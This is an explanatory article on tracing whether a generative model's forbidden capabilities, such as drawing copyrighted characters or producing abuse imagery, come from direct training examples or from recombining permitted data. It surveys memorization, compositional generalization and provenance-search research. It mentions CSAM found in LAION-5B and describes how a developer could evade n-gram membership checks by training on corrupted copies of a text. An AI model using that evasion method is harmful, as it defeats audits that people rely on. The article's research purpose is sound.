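# How to tell whether a model's forbidden capability came from direct examples or from recombining harmless ones

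## What does it mean to ask where a capability came from?

Generative AI models learn from large collections of text or images, and their developers usually want to prevent them from producing some kinds of content. A prohibited category is a class of content that a law, a policy or the developer rules out. A model that produces such content may have learned to do so from examples of that category, which is direct exposure, or it may have combined concepts or facts from permitted examples, which is recombination. The difference matters in lawsuits and for what a developer can claim about its data, and it is easy to guess wrong about which one occurred.

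CommonCanvas is a family of text-to-image models, which turn a written prompt into a picture. Its makers wanted to keep copyrighted material out, so they trained it on roughly 70 million images under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse (*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, 2024). Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) show in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that the model still draws something very like Mickey Mouse when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse". *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that the model also produces recognizable pictures of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man, and describes the training set as free of copyrighted imagery of such characters.

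The explanation is that people take photographs at Disney World and put them online under open licences, and some of those photographs include Mickey Mouse. CommonCanvas's training set contains no unlicensed studio artwork of Mickey Mouse but does contain some pictures with him in them, so whether the model had direct exposure depends on which of these categories one means.

In a much graver case, researchers assumed recombination and then found direct examples. Fortune (2023) reported that anti-abuse researchers had thought image models produced sexual imagery of children by combining "two separate buckets" of online pictures, adult pornography and benign photographs of children. Then Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, examined LAION-5B, an index of nearly six billion captioned image links. Developers had used parts of it to train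 Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator. Thiel matched image fingerprints against databases of known abuse material and found many hundreds of matches.

That settled whether the dataset contained direct examples, but not how much they contributed, because both "buckets" were also in the training data. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel attributed the models' ability to the combination of all this material.

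### Training, weights and filters

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program feeds in examples from the training data, measures how far the model's output is from the right one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Most image generators are trained to remove artificial noise from a picture, using the caption as a guide. After training, the model runs on its weights alone, so the developer could delete the data.

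Origins are hard to trace because no weight corresponds to a particular picture. Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can find a training example in the weights and delete it like a row from a database.

Training usually starts with pretraining, a long stage on broad data, often scraped from the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset to improve the model at some task or change its style. Data filtering happens before either stage. The developer runs a detector over the data and removes whatever it flags.

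*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) defines filtering formally. A concept is a property, such as "is a person less than 18 years old", together with a function that returns true or false for each image. Filtering a set of concepts means removing every image for which at least one of their functions returns true. In practice, a keyword list, a classifier or a human labeller has to serve as that function, so the filter removes the images this detector recognizes, which seldom include every example of the concept.

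Stable Diffusion 2.x shows that finding a forbidden capability in a model reveals little by itself about where the capability came from. Its developers left out training images that a classifier had scored as very likely unsafe for work, but others later got sexually explicit pictures out of the models. The classifier may have missed some explicit images, the models may have recombined what they had learned from permitted ones, or the ability may have come from something else.

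### Three origins, and some other routes

At one extreme, a model reproduces a single training item, such as a paragraph or a photograph, with small changes. More often, it has learned a category from many examples and produces a new member of it. For example, a model trained on thousands of zebra photographs can draw a zebra that matches none of them. Both cases are direct exposure if the examples belong to the prohibited category.

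Recombination requires no training example of the forbidden category. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, one training text states that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday, and another states that Susan's home is in Philadelphia. A model may then generate the statement that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, which appears in neither text. They call this latent information, as opposed to the observed information that the training texts contain outright. Even output that exactly matches a training text can be latent. If a developer removed every document containing a certain phone number and trained the model again, the new model could still generate that number from what it had learned about phone numbers in general.

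Other routes fit neither description, and an investigator who forgets them will blame the wrong data.

The most obvious source besides the original training data is later fine-tuning. Anyone who holds a model's weights can continue training it, and according to Creţu and colleagues, three to ten pictures are enough to teach a model a particular person's face, usually in under an hour on a small graphics processor. In the interview with Hendrix, Thiel estimated that probably thousands of models descend from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The original training data are only part of what each descendant learned from. A case study from Partnership on AI (2024) identifies several routes in that family: abuse material in the training data, explicit images of adults alongside benign images of minors, and fine-tuning by offenders on abuse material. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) found in *No Safe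 Dose* that even fine-tuning on clean data made image models produce unsafe pictures more often.

The user may also supply the missing information. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that has learned nothing about a certain person but a lot about similar people. A user types in the person's address and demographic details, and the model infers something about the person's health. Web search results can also supply missing information when a system places them in the prompt. In such cases, the content comes partly or wholly from outside the weights.

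Components from elsewhere are easier to overlook. A typical text-to-image model has three parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, an autoencoder that translates between pictures and a compressed form, and a denoising network that generates the image. Training all three is expensive, so developers commonly take the encoder and autoencoder ready-made, freeze their weights and train only the denoising network. A developer who filtered every image it trained on has therefore filtered the data behind only one of the three parts. CommonCanvas also depends on a captioning model. Most of its images lacked usable captions, so its developers used the model to generate them, and anything that model had learned about cartoon characters could have entered the training set as text.

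### One picture or a whole category

People often treat an answer to one question about a capability's origin as an answer to another. The first question is whether the developer trained on a particular picture. Researchers call this membership, and it needs a stated definition of "the same item", because a cropped or recompressed copy may or may not count. The second is whether the model would have the capability without training on any pictures of that kind.

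A grid shows the gap. Let concept A be "child" and concept B be "wearing glasses". Creţu and colleagues use this harmless pair in place of a combination that no one could lawfully or ethically test. Suppose the developer has removed every picture of a child wearing glasses.

| | Not B: no glasses | B: glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Not A: no child | Landscapes, adults without glasses | Adults with glasses |
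| A: child | Children without glasses | Empty |

For any picture of a child in glasses, the answer to the item question is no. But the model has trained on many pictures of children and many of glasses on faces, so it may well be able to draw a child in glasses. We need experiments to find out whether real models fill such an empty cell. The grid shows only that "none of these pictures was in the data" and "the model cannot draw this" are different claims.

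Now suppose the empty cell contains 500 pictures and the model draws a child in glasses in 80 of 100 attempts (the numbers are invented). If we remove any one picture and retrain, the rate stays at about 80 because 499 similar pictures remain. If we remove all 500 and the rate falls to 5, direct exposure accounted for nearly all of the ability, even though removing any single picture had almost no effect. If the rate falls only to 70, the model hardly needed those pictures.

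This is why Bogen and colleagues reject an argument a copyright defendant might make, that the plaintiff's work cannot have caused a model's output if a model trained without it would have produced the same output. Copies of the work, and other works derived from it, may still be in the remaining data. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) encounter the same problem in text in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*. When they remove one sentence ending in "United States of America" from a set of Wikipedia articles, the phrase remains in about 500 other places. They deliberately leave those in because they want to measure the effect of one sequence, not the phrase.

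### The question as a counterfactual

Answering either question means comparing what the model does with what it would have done if the developer had trained it without the data in question. An answer to this counterfactual has to specify which data are missing and which behaviour to compare.

For a single item there is a standard definition. Feldman proposed it in 2020 for classifiers, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried it over to text. The counterfactual memorization of a training example x is

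mem(x) = E[ M(A(S), x) | x in S ] − E[ M(A(S), x) | x not in S ]

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures how well that model does on x. For M, Zhang and colleagues use the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly, given the tokens before them. E is an average over random subsets and the randomness in training. The formula gives the expected performance on x of models trained with x, minus that of models trained without it.

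Suppose three small models are trained with a certain document and three without it. The first three predict 86, 90 and 94 per cent of its tokens correctly, an average of 0.90. The other three predict 25, 30 and 35 per cent, an average of 0.30. The score is the difference between the averages, 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so most of the models' ability to predict this document depends on having trained on it. For a piece of boilerplate, the averages might be 0.95 and 0.92, which gives a score of 0.03.

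Zhang and colleagues did this at scale without training a new model for every document. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so each document was in the training set of about 100 models and missing from about 300. An old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65, and a report about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. Two near-duplicate posts about stock options, built on the same template, scored 0.04 each; a model trained without one of them had still trained on many similar posts.

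A low score can therefore mean that the models would have learned the same thing from other data, including near-duplicates of the text. This is why a model can recite a much-repeated passage word for word even though the passage scores close to zero. A low score can also mean that the text was so garbled that even the models trained on it learned little. The difference between the two averages isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but the averages themselves are, because both are high in the first case and low in the second.

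The category question has the same form. Let G be all the training examples in the prohibited category, and let q be the rate at which a model produces prohibited content on a fixed set of prompts. The contribution of direct exposure is then

E[ q(A(D)) ] − E[ q(A(D without G)) ]

where D is the full training set. Whatever rate remains in the second term must come from recombination or one of the other routes, provided that the developer really did remove all of G.

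That proviso matters a lot, because someone has to decide what G includes. Bogen and colleagues ask whether removing Spider-Man from a dataset means removing people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes, and the mathematics doesn't settle this. They also point out that two training runs on identical data can produce noticeably different models. Comparing one model trained with the data to one trained without it therefore gives only weak evidence, which is why the definitions use averages.

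### Why origin is usually a matter of degree

The effect of the direct examples is a difference between two rates, so it can be partial. If a model produces prohibited images on 80 per cent of prompts, and would have done so on 50 per cent without the direct examples, then "it learned this from the examples" and "it would have done this anyway" are both partly right.

The balance also depends on the amount of training data. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) trained image generators on sets of increasing size and sorted their outputs by distance to the nearest training picture and to the nearest other output. Models trained on few pictures mostly copied them. As the sets grew, new images gradually replaced copies, and at intermediate sizes the same model produced both. At those sizes, models also repeatedly produced some images that matched no training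 picture, a few of which appeared to be blends of stored ones. Larger models continued to copy up to larger training set sizes.

Difficulty has a similar effect. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, fine-tuned language models on made-up job applications in which each applicant had a portal number, computed from details in the file by a rule that the text never stated. They varied only the rule and kept the files identical. When the rule was easy, the models worked it out within a few passes over the data and used it to derive the numbers, memorizing almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to find, they instead associated each number with the applicant's name, and this association grew stronger the longer training continued past the point where a developer would normally stop.

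## Can models produce what no training example showed?

Controlled experiments show that models can produce combinations that no training example showed. An experimenter lists every combination of a few simple properties, leaves some out of the training data, trains a model from scratch and then asks it for the missing ones. Because a program draws every training picture, the experimenter knows that the missing combinations never appeared in training, which can't be assumed with pictures from the web.

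### Drawing a combination missing from the data

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, ran an early experiment of this kind on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Each picture showed one circle or triangle, either red or blue and either large or small, giving eight classes. The 5,000 training pictures covered only four: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. Three of the four missing classes differ from some training class in a single property. The fourth, small blue triangles, differs from every training class in at least two.

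The model learned rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass over the data, but until about the tenth it drew nearly everything in red, the most common colour in training. Around the twentieth pass it began to produce blue in the missing classes closest to the training data. Small blue triangles appeared quite suddenly around the fortieth.

The improvement is sudden because a picture counts as a small blue triangle only if its size, colour and shape are all right. Okawa and colleagues therefore multiplied the three probabilities. Suppose shape and size are each right with probability 0.95 and colour with probability 0.10 (invented numbers). The product is 0.09. If colour then improves to 0.95, the product jumps to 0.86, although the model has learned only one new thing. Colour was also the limiting property in the experiment.

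They also give a toy formula. If a model has probability p of acquiring a given basic ability at each training step, and never forgets it, the probability that it has acquired all n of the abilities it needs by step t is

P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, a model has a 90 per cent chance of having learned a single ability after 45 steps. Reaching the same chance takes 66 steps for three abilities together and 79 for six. Each additional ability adds a smaller delay than the last, so a model that keeps training may acquire many combinations within a short time. The formula assumes that abilities are learned independently, which may not be true of real ones.

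### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* that a model may be able to draw a combination missing from its training data well before a normal request produces it. They trained a model on large red, large blue and small red circles and requested small blue ones. Early in training, the model drew circles from the nearest training class instead. In some of the five training runs, it learned to draw small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, but in others it never did.

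They then tried two less ordinary ways of asking: exaggerating the colour value in the request, and adding the numerical pattern for "blue" directly to the model's internal activity. Both worked in all five runs from about 6,000 training steps. The same interventions failed before that point, so something in the weights must have changed. This counts against the objection that the interventions simply hand the model the answer.

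The gap was wider with photographs of celebrities. When the training data contained no women in hats, ordinary prompts still failed to produce one after two million training steps, while interventions succeeded from roughly 500,000 steps. So when a developer's prompts fail to produce prohibited content, the model may still be able to produce it.

### What makes recombination succeed or fail

Both studies are old, and their models were tiny. Two papers from 2026 used larger grids to test when recombination works and found that it depends heavily on how many different combinations the model has trained on.

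In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of properties and varied the share of possible combinations in the training data. The table gives the percentage accuracy for one property in each pair on combinations missing from training.

| Pair of properties | Property scored | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% |
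|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and position | Colour | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Position and shape | Shape | 13 | 55 | 100 |
| Colour and count | Count | 38 | 38 | 97 |
| Size and shape | Size | 26 | 51 | 72 |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13 | 14 | 10 |

A separate test with colours and shapes held the total number of pictures fixed. Adding new combinations improved accuracy, while adding more pictures of the same combinations gave no consistent gain. The model got about 40 per cent of the colour-shape pairs missing from training right when each shape appeared in two colours on average, and all of them right with six or more colours per shape.

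In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) saw the same decline with rendered three-dimensional scenes as they removed more combinations from a ten-by-ten grid. Unlike Sethi and colleagues, they found that larger datasets helped, perhaps because their smaller ones had too little data for the model to learn to count.

How often each component appears in training also matters. Okawa and colleagues found that their model learned colour quickly from about ten pictures of large blue circles, but did not learn shape at all without a larger number of large red triangles. They suggest that an imperfect filter may be enough if it keeps a concept below such a threshold. That seems optimistic for real datasets, because the threshold differed between two properties of the same simple drawings and nobody would know it in advance.

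The model must also be able to tell the components apart. In another of their experiments, the only small shapes in the training data were blue triangles, and no two training classes differed in size alone. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Captions can cause the same confusion. As Park and colleagues deleted the word "red" from more and more of the captions for red triangles, the triangles the model drew when asked for blue ones turned purple and then red, as if it had learned that being red was part of being a triangle.

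By this standard, the grid of children and glasses is a favourable case for recombination, because photographs of adults with and without glasses show what glasses add to a face.

Jeong and colleagues found that models recombined colours most easily, then numbers of objects, and then spatial relations. The models' mistakes with colours and numbers were near misses, such as a purple that was too red or one sphere too many, but their mistakes with spatial relations had no clear pattern. When asked to draw two kinds of object that had never appeared together in a training picture, the model often drew only one of them. In the shape and count failure listed in the table, the model mostly drew objects that touched, so they merged into a single blob.

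Recombination is also different from going beyond the range of the training data. Sethi and colleagues trained a model on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. It succeeded at unseen radii up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not help.

Finally, some of the variation does not come from the data. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a study of data attribution, reports that leaving out the labels of some training examples, a common step in training image generators, severely damaged recombination. Chance also matters. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models to draw arrows at given angles, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. Four drew arrows accurately at every angle outside the training range, and three failed badly at the angles farthest from it.

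### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

The inference that Carlos would be in Philadelphia needed only two texts, but *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) studies inferences that draw on thousands. In inductive out-of-context reasoning, as the paper calls it, a model trains on many documents that together imply a fact, and later uses that fact when none of the documents is in its prompt.

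In their best-known example, they renamed Paris "City 50337" and generated thousands of statements about its distance and direction from known cities, for example that it lies 16,900 km from Sydney. One distance only narrows the location to a large circle around Sydney, but several distances together determine it. They left out every known city within 2,000 km so that no close neighbour would reveal the location, and added noise so that the distances would not exactly match figures the model had already learned.

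Then they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 5,000 such statements for each of five disguised cities, in one pass through the data. In a new conversation, with no distances in the prompt, they asked which city was disguised. Across ten fine-tuned models, the answer was right 56 per cent of the time. The models also put 57 per cent probability on the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. No training statement had named Paris as the answer or mentioned food.

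City names were one of five tasks:

| Task | Training documents | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from a numbered city | Which city it is | Named it 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but its probabilities revealed the bias in 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name | The formula | Wrote correct code for most simple functions, and struggled with more complex ones |
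| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two functions they are | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even | The value of each hidden variable | 80% probability on the right value |

The models may have recalled the training statements when questioned and done the reasoning then. To check, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, without letting it write out its reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on the ones with cities, coins and parities. This suggests that those models had already pieced the facts together during training.

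Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with the larger GPT-4 on four tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. Both models were unreliable on complicated structures, and the training sets contained little except relevant hints. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous facts in this way, but much stronger models have since replaced them.

### What newer models can combine

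The closest later evidence concerns chains of facts. Answering the question about food in City 50337 requires two facts, that the city is Paris, which the model learned in fine-tuning, and what the cuisine of Paris is, which it learned long before. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could sometimes chain an invented fact from fine-tuning to a real one they already knew, but failed to chain two invented facts. Models may therefore more easily infer information that was filtered out of their training data when some of the facts they need are well known.

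By early 2026 models had improved at chaining known facts without writing out any steps. The blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested them on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-step questions correctly and 34 per cent of three-step ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 per cent, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Chaining known facts is a different skill from inferring an unstated fact from thousands of hints, so these figures are not reliable evidence of how the models would do on City 50337.

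A model can also infer a behaviour from a description of it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on text describing a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, that speaks German. When prompted as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although its training had included no German replies by Pangolin.

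Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the task. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots named Pangolin, Albatross and Axolotl. Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that start with vowels. Then they showed each model examples of one chatbot's replies, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

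After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 per cent of the time. It already did so 49 per cent of the time with no examples, so the replies strengthened an existing tendency. GPT-4o failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

In a second experiment, more directly relevant to filtering, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words starting with vowels. A model previously trained on descriptions of Axolotl reached 50 per cent such words after four rounds, while a model without that training needed all seven. The descriptions had made the behaviour easier to learn, though they contained no examples of it. A filter that removes only examples of prohibited content would leave such descriptions in place.

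Models can also extend what they learn much further than the data require. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues taught a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it began to behave in general as though it were living in that century.

Models can also draw false conclusions when they recombine what they learned. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found in five language models that the same tendency to associate concepts produces both valid and false inferences, depending on whether the concepts are causally related. A model that recombines permitted facts about chemistry may well confidently present a recipe that doesn't work.

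### Memorized examples as raw material

*Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows why evidence of memorization should not count as evidence against recombination, or vice versa.

Researchers trained small image networks to add the values of three pictures, most of them handwritten digits. The training data also included ten unfamiliar characters, each with a value from 0 to 9 and each appearing exactly once. The test examples contained two of these characters together, which no training example did. To get the sum right, a network had to learn each character's value from a single example and then add the two values in a new combination.

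They then trained the same networks with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorization. In the simplest design, which computes a value for each picture and adds the three, the error on the new combinations rose from 0.18 to 2.87, while the error on the training examples rose only from 0.0004 to 0.0245. A network that mixed the three pictures from its first layer had errors around 23 on the new combinations with or without the penalty, so memorization helped only where the architecture allowed the parts to be combined.

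They also prove a version of this for linear models. Suppose a model has learned from many examples that two common features add 2 and 3 to a total. It then trains on one example that contains both of them and a rare feature, with a total of 9. The rare feature must add 4, and the model can use that value in any new sum. If the labels contain noise, the value learned for the rare feature includes the noise from its single example.

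These were small networks that predict numbers, and generators of text or images may behave differently. Still, the result shows that an output can be new as a whole even if part of it depends on one memorized example. If that example is somebody's photograph, the model could have recombined what it had learned and still needed that photograph.

### From "could have" to "did"

These experiments show what a model can do without direct examples, but not how a particular commercial model produced a particular output. If direct examples were in its training data, the model may have used them even though it could have produced the output without them. Anti-abuse researchers overlooked that possibility until Thiel searched LAION-5B.

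Researchers must guard against a similar error when they test whether language models can chain facts. One question in Yang, Kassner and colleagues' *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly without chaining any facts, because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often occur in the same texts. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Outsiders usually cannot make that check for a company's model, because the training data are secret.

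The experiments help an investigator judge which explanation is more plausible. If the output pairs a common object with an unusual colour, and both appear in many settings in the training data, recombination is easy to believe. If the output contains an exact arrangement of many objects, or a size far outside the range in the permitted data, recombination is a much weaker explanation, and there is more reason to look for direct examples, later fine-tuning or information in the prompt.

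## Does a matching text or image settle the question?

The easiest way to look for direct examples is to compare the model's output with known texts or images, or to search the training data for something similar. A close match can be good evidence that a developer trained the model on an item, but it is much weaker evidence that the model needed that item to gain the capability. A failed search proves less than people tend to assume.

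What an investigator can try depends on access:

| Method | What it does | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | Looks for pieces of the output in the training text | The full training data, or a public collection that may overlap with it |
| Nearest-neighbour search | Finds the training picture most similar to an output | The training pictures and a measure of similarity |
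| Completion test | Prompts the model with the start of a text and checks whether it produces the rest | The text, and permission to prompt the model |
| Membership inference | Judges from the model's behaviour whether it trained on an item | The item, and usually the probabilities the model gives to tokens |

### Searching the training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches everything the OLMo language models trained on. The search is possible because the models' developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data. One model's training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

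Scanning all of that for every query would take too long, so the tool uses infini-gram, a search engine that keeps a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a computer can find them much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. For each token in the model's answer, OLMoTrace looks up where the text from that token onward would fall in the list. It then compares that text with the entries on either side to find the longest stretch that also occurs in the training data. The tool keeps the stretches that are longest and contain the rarest tokens, and displays up to ten documents for each. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

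When a model solved a competition mathematics problem, a search found a line of its calculation word for word in the training data. The model also wrote a story in the style of Tolkien containing the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", which matched fan fiction about hobbits. These matches don't show whether the model learned the text from those documents, learned it from others, or would have written it anyway. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output.

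Outsiders rarely have a commercial model's training data, but they can search public collections. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) provides a web page for finding exact phrases in several very large collections, including part of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A match shows only that the developer could have used the text.

Exact search also misses altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. The tool handled passages of 7 tokens well, which seldom contained a renamed variable. In passages longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short fragments that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

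### Finding the nearest picture

A generated picture almost never matches a training picture pixel for pixel, so researchers usually compare the two with SSCD, a neural network that detects copies. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures that look like copies of each other get similar lists. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) scores a generated picture x by its closest match among all training pictures y:

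C(x) = max SSCD(x, y)

Here SSCD(x, y) is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Researchers disagree about how high a similarity score must be for a picture to count as a copy. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) sets the threshold at 0.7. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) requires more than 0.9, treats anything below 0.5 as new and leaves scores in between unlabelled, so a picture that scores 0.8 counts as a copy only under the first paper's threshold. *Finding DoRI* (2025) notes that partial copies can score below the threshold, for instance when a model reproduces the composition of a training picture but changes the textures.

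A high score may also mean that many training pictures look alike. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) flags an output only if the nearest training picture is at least 1.5 times closer than the second nearest. This distinguishes a copy of one picture from an output that resembles many pictures. The test fails if the training set contains the same picture twice, because both copies are equally close.

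Another check measures whether a model's output is closer to its nearest training item or to its nearest item in a set that the researchers held out of training. If the model copies, its outputs should be closer to the training items. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) warns that this comparison can mislead. Researchers often train on 80 per cent of the data and hold out 20, so the training set is four times larger and will usually contain a closer item by chance. A fair comparison has to correct for the difference in size.

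It also matters how someone got the picture out of the model. *Finding DoRI* reports that researchers can force a model to produce a picture it never trained on by adjusting the numbers that represent the prompt. A few adjustments are enough for memorized pictures, but for others the numbers have to grow to extreme values. A match from an ordinary prompt is therefore much better evidence that the model trained on the picture than a match from an input someone tuned until the picture appeared.

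### Passages that models complete after their removal

If a model correctly continues a long passage that nobody could guess, that suggests the passage was in its training data. Developers mostly define membership in a dataset by n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) counts a text as a member if it shares at least one n-gram with any text in the dataset. The choice of n varies a lot. When checking whether test questions had leaked into their training data, Llama 3's developers looked for shared runs of 8 tokens, and GPT-4's developers looked for shared runs of 50 characters.

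Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues used retraining to test how well the definition works. They trained language models of GPT-2's design, with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, prompted each model with the first 25 and checked whether its most likely continuation exactly matched the other 25. The smallest model completed 76,648 passages and the largest 175,813. The researchers deleted these passages from the data, trained new models from scratch on what remained and repeated the test.

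With only exact copies of the 50 tokens deleted, the new models still completed up to 40 per cent of the passages, and the share was fairly stable across model sizes. Stricter filters deleted any stretch of text that had a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens in common with one of the passages. With the 5-token filter, the models completed about 1 per cent of the passages. But that filter removed 31 per cent of the training data, compared with 1.6 per cent for the 10-token filter and 0.05 per cent for exact copies.

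Many of the surviving passages came from pages built on a template. One was the opening of a genealogy page, which the model continued with a question about the origin, crest and coat of arms of the Irish McSweeney family. Deleting that passage leaves similar text about other families, and the model can copy the surname from the prompt. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues searched the data for text similar to a few randomly chosen surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one. The filter had missed these because the runs of text they shared with the passages were shorter than its limit.

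The few passages that remained after the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Models trained on entirely different data could often complete these too, so completing them did not require training on any particular text.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found no passage that a model had composed creatively. In the cases they traced, the filter had missed text that anyone would call a copy. Someone who knew only that the filter had removed the passages might have mistaken the 40 per cent for evidence of recombination.

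A dishonest developer could exploit this gap by training a model to recite a text and then truthfully reporting that no long run of the text's tokens was in the data. In a further experiment, the researchers took texts too recent to be in the models' original training data, including a social media post and part of a New York Times article. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of each text. When about half of the post's tokens were replaced with random ones, even the smallest model, with half a billion weights, learned to recite the post word for word. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also often worked, because capitals change how a text divides into tokens. Cutting the text into short chunks mostly failed. Larger models generally did better.

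### Memory assembled from near-copies

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much a near-copy contributes to memorization. They further trained four small language models on data containing artificial 100-token passages and altered versions of them, then calculated how many exact copies would have produced the same memorization. If ten altered copies have the effect of six exact ones, for example, each altered copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy.

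| Change to the copy | Worth, if an exact copy is 1 |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | 0.53 |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The last three rows come from a single model, GPT-Neo 1.3B. Paraphrases contributed more to memorization when they kept more of the original wording, and replacing tokens with sensible alternatives instead of random ones increased memorization only a little. The models seem to have memorized words much more than meaning. These results concern recitation, though, and a paraphrased set of instructions might still teach a model how to carry them out even if it does little to help the model recite the original.

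Near-copies are also common. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a training set of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose passages that still had 1,000 exact copies and estimated, from a sample of 5 per cent of the data, that each had about 4,000 further copies within 14 edits. Developers often also delete repeated runs of 50 tokens, but the researchers estimated that this would still leave about 2,500 copies of each passage within 20 edits. Some near-copies come from Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which follow the same template and change only the name and a few details.

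Related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so a model that reproduces a sequence from one organism might have learned it from a relative. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted Evo 2, a model that generates DNA, with short pieces of viral and bacterial sequences. They recorded 22 cases in which it produced a long stretch that matched a single record in the part of the training data they searched. They then screened out cases with near-identical relatives in the collection that supplied the prompts. When they counted relatives as near-identical at 99 per cent identity or more, 11 cases remained. At 98 per cent or more, 4 remained.

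### Was the text predictable anyway?

Sometimes a model completes a passage simply because its ending is common. Tiwari and colleagues propose a test for this that needs no retraining. They split a training passage into a beginning p and an ending s, and call it memorized only if

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

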